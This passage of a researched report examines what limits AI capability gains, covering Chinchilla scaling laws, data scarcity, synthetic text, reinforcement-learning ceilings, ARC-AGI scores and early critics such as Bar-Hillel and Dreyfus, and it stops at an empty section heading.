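Between 2020 and early 2022, the largest language models tripled in size, but developers still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens of text. Developers left much more text on the web unused because the leading scaling law of the time implied that extra compute should go mainly into bigger models.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked that advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula that now carries the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

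loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

With 300 billion tokens, the third term is 0.25. A bigger model shrinks only the second term, so no model size can bring the loss below about 1.94.

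In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues showed that these constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. The Chinchilla team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Its paper had also rounded β too coarsely. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

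The limit on loss for 300 billion tokens rises only from 1.94 to 1.95. But in the corrected formula, just 0.13 of that loss comes from the shortage of text, about half as much as in the original.

Here is what the corrected formula predicts for four well-known models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Loss from model size | Loss from lack of text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
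| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

MT-NLG used nearly three times as much training compute as GPT-3, and its predicted loss is 0.014 lower. Chinchilla used less compute than MT-NLG, yet its predicted loss is a further 0.021 lower. A model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match that loss.

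The test results support this. DeepMind trained Chinchilla and Gopher with similar amounts of compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, with no examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. Chinchilla was still trained to predict text, so a poor training objective can't be the whole reason that earlier large models repeated so many misconceptions.

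The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser and stored its weights more precisely during training. Both changes helped in tests on smaller models.

### Why developers had used too little text

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law implied that a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward a model about 30 times larger, trained on only about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should both grow tenfold.

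Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted parameters. A language model begins with a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left the table's parameters out of their counts because the results then fell on cleaner curves. The table can hold most of a small model's parameters, but it holds only a small share of a large model's. By a formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million outside it has 122 million. The second model is about 21 times as large as the first, but it appears 100 times as large when the table is left out. Leaving the table out therefore exaggerates how fast the best model size grows.

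Pearce and Song tested this by training five tiny models. When they counted every parameter, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, close to Chinchilla's 0.50. When they left out the embeddings, the same training runs gave 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Other researchers attribute the discrepancy to different details, including how Kaplan's team tuned the optimiser. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice to increase model size and training data in proportion.

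For about two years, developers trained models on too little text, even though more was available. They lacked an accurate rule for dividing compute between model size and text, and the experiments that produced the wrong rule had used models too small to reveal the error. Returns on compute were poor in that period, but bigger models kept improving.

### More compute with the same text

A real shortage begins when a developer has used all the suitable text, and the obvious response is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested this in about 400 training runs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times over ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

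Further repetition was worth less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

effective data = U + 15·U·(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the amount of different text and R the number of repetitions after the first pass. The formula gives:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
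| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

This is a ceiling in the sense used throughout this report, and it is optimistic because some of their models got worse after many passes, which the formula does not allow for.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if compute cost nothing. With standard settings, too many passes made the models overfit, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was a much stronger dose of an old technique, weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. At 30 times the usual strength, bigger models did better again, and their loss followed

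loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so making it bigger still would achieve almost nothing.

But that limit depended on the training method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues next trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the loss predicted for a single model of unlimited size. With better settings, the limit for a large group of such models was 3.27. Combining all their improvements had the same effect as training on 5.17 times as much text. Most of this gain remained when they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, so users need not run all eight.

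A different training objective may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to restore missing parts of a text, make better use of repeated text than models that predict the next token.

Together these experiments show that a text shortage can stop more compute from helping, and that better methods can move the point at which this happens. But the experiments were small. Developers now train on about 100,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used, and the same savings may not apply at that scale.

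### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the effective stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

The estimate depends heavily on judgements about quality. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the pages in Google's index held about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of these without making models much worse, and that training on the usable part repeatedly would be equivalent to having three to five times as much data.

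Their first forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It failed because researchers learned to use the existing supply better. Carefully filtered web pages proved as good as books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold, and training on the same text repeatedly did less harm than expected.

Published training runs still use far less text than the estimated stock. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that one of the leading Chinese models was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the central estimate. Yet *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) says the most advanced developers are already moving from a shortage of compute to a shortage of text. It bases this on a projection that the next hundredfold increase in compute would require about ten times as much text, and that the web could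 supply only about a tenth of what developers needed. The stock estimate and the projection can both be right, because the web contains a lot of text that nobody would want to train on. The leading American companies no longer publish enough to show how close they are to a shortage.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also use compute to make more text, usually by having a language model rewrite existing documents, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The developers found variety harder to maintain than quantity, because synthetic text on that scale easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. They did not check whether the text was correct, since strict checking would have removed too much of that variety.

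It is not obvious why training on rewritten text should help, since a rewritten document contains no facts that were missing from both the original and the model that rewrote it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether the rewriting model limits the gain. In one experiment they trained a model on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite them, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best one trained on the original text alone. The process added no outside knowledge, so the gain came from spending more compute on the same information.

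Their other experiment is harder to interpret because the rewriting model had been trained on different text. At 10²² operations, a mixture with 32% rewritten text worked best for general web text. The resulting model used a tenth of its rewriter's training compute and beat it on 10 of 16 collections, though it was slightly worse on average. For mathematics and code, training only on rewritten text was far better than training only on the originals. But the rewriter had been trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, so part of the benefit was probably knowledge passed on from those collections.

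The best share of synthetic text increased with compute in both experiments. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that larger models gained more from synthetic text, but that using a more capable model to generate the text eventually stopped helping. Synthetic text therefore eases the shortage but requires more compute, and nobody has yet shown how far it can replace new text.

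### Had pretraining stopped paying?

The reports about OpenAI's Orion in November 2024 led to a public dispute over pretraining, the initial training to predict text. According to TIME, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought gains from bigger models had levelled off. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the field had hit a wall, possibly because fresh data had run out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from scaling laws.

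Most of these people had something at stake. Altman and Anthropic were raising money to build larger models, while Sutskever had founded a company with less compute than its rivals. None of them published a loss curve that would have settled the question.

Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, offered a more mundane explanation. GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3 and used a hundred times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase would have needed up to a million chips, more than any cluster then had. People at the companies had also expected an enormous advance, so a model that was only good would have disappointed them.

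OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's launch figures compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, so more pretraining still helped. But OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew the newer model from its developer API within five months. A much smaller model with different training did far better than GPT-4.5 on mathematics, though it knew far fewer facts.

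These results look more like diminishing returns than a stall. We cannot tell whether they were worse than a scaling law would have predicted, because OpenAI published neither the model's loss nor its training compute.

### Training models to reason

OpenAI had previewed the alternative in September 2024 with o1-preview, which people inside the company called "GPT-4o with reasoning", according to TIME. If the name was accurate, the underlying model was about the same size as before, and the gains came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

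The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clearer test in January 2025. It gave a pretrained model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote out its reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers to each question counted. By DeepSeek's figures, the reinforcement learning used only about 4% as much chip time as pretraining.

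The pretrained model already solved some of the problems, so it earned rewards often enough to learn from them. OpenAI's Universe agents had lacked that starting point. Pretraining and reinforcement learning were each much more useful here when combined. Reinforcement learning may also have limits, and researchers have since estimated upper limits on its performance.

### The ARC-AGI record

The best-measured case of a stall in language models is ARC-AGI, a test that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules are new each time, so remembering a lot of text is little help. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported these scores for its first version:

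| Model | Released or previewed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 76% |
| o3 (preview), with 172 times the run-time compute | December 2024 | 88% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10% |

Scores barely moved in the roughly four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, while training compute grew about a hundredfold, which meets the definition of a stall. GPT-4.5 was close to a test of the old method with more compute, and it scored only a few points higher than GPT-4o. o1-preview, which was probably the same size as GPT-4o, reached 18%.

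But only training compute had grown much. GPT-4o answered almost at once, whereas o3 could write out very long chains of reasoning and try many answers. Part of the jump therefore came from more compute at run time, which earlier models had no good way to use. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on many of the test's public practice puzzles, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

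Scoring may have exaggerated the stall as well. An answer counts only if every square is right, so a model could get better at finding the rules for years before it produced a perfect grid. The puzzles also did not require an enormous model. In a 2020 contest, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations solved about 20% of a similar set. Language models, like the Go programs of the early 2000s, lacked a way to search for answers they could not find immediately.

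Models improved faster on the next two versions of the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with interactive environments. At release, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

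Neither of the later tests shows another stall. Their designers chose tasks that existing models could not do, so the first scores were bound to be close to zero, and there was no long period in which compute rose without improving them. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so thirty points depended on the software around the model. A low score may therefore partly reflect that software rather than a missing ability.

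### How much of performance does compute explain?

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated how much of the differences in scores came from training compute, release date and developer. Results from a single test can't show what limited language models in general.

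More compute does not guarantee a better model. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models, and also allowing for date and developer still left nearly half unexplained. Even within one company, and after adjusting for date, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

Compute mattered far more among the best models. It accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best late one. In the paper's statistical model, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to 69%. The top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole field were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 had the highest score in the data, but it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models typically did.

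This is good evidence against a general stall before March 2025, though the percentages should be treated with caution. The 88% is for a single model, and OpenAI has never published that model's compute. Mertens and colleagues also calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, so a model trained on more text automatically counts as having used more compute, and a shortage of text would be hard to detect. Their measure leaves out run-time compute, and most of the models came too early to show the effect of training on reasoning.

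The differences between developers are also hard to interpret. Microsoft's models appeared to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. But Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from text that bigger models had written, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into those bigger models.

Meta is the most prominent example of a company with a great deal of compute and disappointing models. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, one of the largest supplies in the world. But its Llama 4 models of April 2025 did not match the best models, and Meta postponed the largest of them, Behemoth. Chips alone were evidently not enough, though Meta also used them to rank posts and advertisements, not only to train language models. It has not published the experiments that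 would show whether Llama 4 suffered from poor data, a poor training method or a failed run.

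## Can a ceiling be measured before it is reached?

Before paying for a full run, developers can try to estimate a method's ceiling by training briefly or training small models, then fitting a curve to the scores and extending it. However, curves with very different limits may fit the same short stretch of data. The most thorough attempts so far concern reinforcement learning of language models.

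### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described a model's score after an amount of training compute C with this formula:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped on a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten.

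Halving C_mid has the same effect as doubling compute, so an improvement that changes only C_mid is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If an improvement raises the ceiling, A, no amount of extra compute without that improvement can match scores above the old ceiling.

Suppose two methods both start from a score of 0 and have B = 1. Method one has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 1, and method two has a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 4:

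| Compute | Method one | Method two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Someone who stopped at compute 4 and picked the method with the higher score would choose method one, which can never pass 0.6. Fitting curves would help, because method one's gains are already slowing by then. But method two's ceiling would be hard to estimate from data up to compute 4. A curve with a ceiling of 1.0, a midpoint of 6.3 and a steepness of 0.90 stays within 0.005 of method two from compute 1 to compute 4, then climbs to 0.92 at compute 100. Distinguishing the two curves by compute 4 would require very precise scores.

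### How well early fits predicted later scores

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curve, because early scores rose quickly and did not follow it.

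The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and one fitted to the whole run gave 0.655. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

The result depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same first half put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. When the researchers left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, where the two formulas are nearly identical.

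These forecasts also came late. The published values of B and C_mid show how much of the total gain each run had already made when the researchers stopped fitting:

| Run | Fit used data up to | Gain made by then | Run continued to | Gain made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 8,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 16,000 GPU-hours | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 45,000 GPU-hours | 98% |
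| 8-billion-parameter model, larger batches | 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 100,000 GPU-hours | 98% |

In each case the model was already close to its ceiling. The forecasts were accurate and saved at least half the cost of a run, but they are weak evidence that anyone could have found the ceiling from the first tenth of the data.

The formula also applies only while training stays stable. A run with an older recipe, similar to DeepSeek's, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when more of the model's answers ran past the length limit. The S-curve can flatten but never fall, so it cannot predict such a failure. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of answers that get cut off, since training with their usual batch size typically broke down when this share reached 10% to 15%.

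### Which changes raised the ceiling

Some changes to the method raised A:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the smaller model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

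The rule for turning rewards into changes in the weights also affected the ceiling. With DAPO, a popular rule, one setting that limits how far each update can go affected it too. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers and how to rescale the rewards, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

Allowing longer answers moved the curve's midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,300, so the model trailed the version with shorter answers for a long time before the curves crossed. Small batches also performed better than large ones at first but worse later.

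Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and removed them one at a time. Nearly every version reached the same ceiling to within 0.02, including the one without the more precise arithmetic. That arithmetic had raised the older recipe's ceiling by 0.09, and it helped again when they trained Llama 4 Scout. Testing a component in one version of a method therefore does not show whether it will be the bottleneck in another.

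### Curves with and without a ceiling

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, asked whether such data can show that a ceiling exists at all. They compared the S-curve with a formula that has none:

score = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

In one of the two formulas, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. Researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

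Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fitted about equally well. On AIME 2024, the S-curve accounted for 98.1% of the variation in the first model's scores, and the formula without a ceiling accounted for 98.2%. During the extra training, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the other model's scores levelled off on most tests, a difference that could not be predicted from the earlier fits.

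The fitted ceilings also changed with the measure of compute. For the second model's scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the S-curve gave a ceiling of 48.5% using GPU-hours and 38.0% using training steps. The model had reached 36.7% by step 200, which was 11.8 percentage points below the first ceiling but only 1.3 below the second. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

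This does not contradict the earlier results. Khatri and colleagues continued training until much closer to saturation and tested their models on the same kind of problems they were trained on. Cheng and colleagues fitted shorter runs and also tested skills that the training did not target. They found coding and planning scores harder to predict than mathematics scores.

A stable fit does not show that a ceiling exists. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its S-curves barely changed when the researchers removed up to the last 30% of the data, and that the fitted ceilings varied by only 1.1% when they dropped a random half of the data. Such checks can detect the effect of noisy scores, but every repeated fit uses the same formula, which assumes a ceiling. The paper treats fitted ceilings as an extra way to compare methods and "not a substitute for real long-running performance".

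Longer extrapolations sometimes work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting. In the game Craftax the predictions were accurate, although the best results for each amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. A formula can therefore predict results well over the next range of compute without describing the whole curve correctly.

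### Can anyone measure a ceiling before training starts?

If reinforcement learning only made a model favour answers it could already produce, researchers could measure the model's ceiling before training it. They would let the model try each problem many times, and any problem it never solved would remain unsolved after training.

Cheng and colleagues' results count against this shortcut. They gave the Qwen model 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in BoxNet, a set of 100 puzzles about moving boxes. It solved 34 before reinforcement learning, 51 after training on mathematics, and 67 after training on mathematics and programming. But on AIME 2024, training on mathematics reduced the number solved within 1,024 attempts from 27 of 30 to 25, although the model became much more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

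The BoxNet gains do not prove that the model learned entirely new solutions. A problem with no successes in 1,024 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and reinforcement learning can make such rare successes common. But forecasting the ceiling takes a lot of computing power if the test needs far more than 1,024 attempts per problem.

Pretraining gives a better early signal. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in chess, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. The researchers pretrained models of different sizes on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Their main analysis covers 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

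Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 would mean the order of the losses perfectly predicted the order of the scores. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

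Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out all the models of one size and predicting their scores from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was at most 0.017 for the three smaller sizes, but 0.048 for the largest. The formula was least accurate at predicting the scores of larger models from smaller ones, which is what developers need.

Most of these predictions concern the score at a given amount of compute, not the ceiling. The researchers found the ceiling "weakly identified" in most of their runs, which ended before the curve flattened. They could estimate it only for the ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model, and thought that estimating it for larger models would take about ten times as much reinforcement learning. In those ten runs, the ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher when pretraining loss was lower. The limit on reinforcement learning therefore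 depended on pretraining, and a developer who saw only the flattening curve might have wrongly blamed reinforcement learning.

### From loss to task scores

Developers usually plan pretraining by predicting a model's loss, for example with the Chinchilla formula. To forecast capability, they also have to predict how well a model with that loss will do on a given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

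Some trends also depended on how researchers set up the experiment. Measuring the loss on a different collection of text could reverse which training data looked better. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study and followed a clean trend in another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's results looked flat only because its models' losses were too similar to show a trend, not because progress had stalled.

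The paper limits its conclusion to current practice, and later work has improved on that practice. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the intermediate step and predicted scores directly from training compute:

−ln(score) = k/C^α

The values of k and α differ from task to task. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. If a model scores 25% and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side, its next scores are 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%.

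The researchers ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit it, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps add up.

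This is a good answer to the claim that task scores are unpredictable, but it does not help much with finding ceilings. The formula approaches 100%, though Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version that levels off below 100%, for tests with ambiguous or wrongly marked questions. They fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it cannot be fitted where every small model fails, as GPT-3 did on ARC-AGI.

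Other researchers have replaced the simple formula or the score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens, because averaging those losses discards useful information. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% less than a widely used formula's. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates substitute measures that change more smoothly than accuracy. During the training that follows pretraining, its error on AIME was still about three times its average error on four other tests.

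Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed AI agents for 12 hours on 134 tasks and fitted S-curves to their progress. For all five models, data from the first 6.5 hours accurately predicted the average score over the remaining time, but progress on single tasks was erratic. A smooth average can therefore hide a stall on one task that might point to a missing input.

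Small models can also seem to stop improving because settings such as the learning rate were badly chosen, even when the method has not reached its limit. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied these settings while training models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not reliably see any scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found one that accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

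### The ceiling of a known method

With long enough runs and careful tuning, an experiment can estimate where a particular method's performance will level off. Researchers can also test whether a known input is holding the method back by varying that input and checking whether the ceiling moves. Shen and colleagues did this with pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues did it with answer length and batch size. A developer can use such results to decide when to stop buying compute for the current method and which of the tested changes to pay for.

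The experiment cannot show the effect of a change that nobody has thought to try. A developer who fitted the S-curve before adding more precise arithmetic would have correctly found a ceiling of 0.52 for that program, but the more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling to 0.61. The curve did not show that rounding differences were lowering the ceiling. Researchers at the Chinese company MiniMax identified this cause by comparing the probabilities that two copies of the same model assigned to the same tokens. One copy generated answers and the other learned from them.

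In 2006, Go programmers could not have learned that they needed to build a search tree by measuring more exactly how little their programs gained from extra random games.

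## Did anyone see the past bottlenecks coming?

For most of AI's history, people could not measure a ceiling in this way and had to judge from argument and experience whether something was missing. Several critics between 1960 and 1973 thought so, while other researchers forecast progress by extending hardware trends. Enough time has passed to check whether each of them was right about what the obstacle was, how long it would last, and what would remove it.

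### The box in the pen

In the 1950s many researchers hoped that computers would soon translate Russian scientific papers without human help. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised a conference on the subject in 1952, came to think this was unattainable. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave the example of a boy who finds his toy box after looking for it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers know that the sentence means the enclosure because a toy box does not fit inside a writing tool. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

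The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the things described. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

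When colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know too many facts to list. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so.

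Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, also worked out why faster computers would not help. In his example, 100 scientists read a page that costs £2 to translate, whether by human or machine. Each scientist needs six minutes to read the human translation and twelve to read the machine's clumsy one, and their time costs £1 an hour. The total is £12 with the human translator and £22 with the machine. If the next generation of computers translated the page in ten seconds instead of a minute, at half the price, the machine's total would fall only to £21.

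Bar-Hillel identified the obstacle correctly. Language models now routinely handle sentences like his, but that took about sixty years, so he was also right that it would not happen in "the foreseeable future". In 1962 he wrote that machine translation, even of scientific text, "will never approach that of qualified human translators", which today's models have proved wrong. He had considered using machines that learn, the eventual remedy, but called the idea premature. Weaver was partly right too, since language models do use the surrounding words to work out a word's meaning, though only after training on a vast amount of other text.

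### Dreyfus on digital computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended this argument to most of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), using the example of betting on a horse. A program could consider the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored some facts in advance would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem by keeping such possibilities at the edge of their awareness.

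Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not do this because they need definite, separate pieces of information, and that "the boundary is near". He expected long-run progress to come from non-digital machines, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had imagined a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus had correctly identified an ability that programs lacked, but it did not require non-digital hardware. Neural networks fit Shannon's description reasonably well, and they run on digital computers.

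Dreyfus was also too pessimistic about chess, which he put in the same category as Go. To score a chess position, a program has to judge which pieces are in danger, but that depends on other features of the position, which may in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. He expected programs either to use crude definitions and play badly or to get stuck in this circular reasoning. Chess programs succeeded with fairly crude definitions and very deep search. He had conceded that only experiment could show how far faster machines would get, but in 1972 he published a book-length critique, *What Computers Can't Do*.

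In the short run, Dreyfus was more accurate than the optimists. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old beginner.

### Minsky and Papert on single-layer networks

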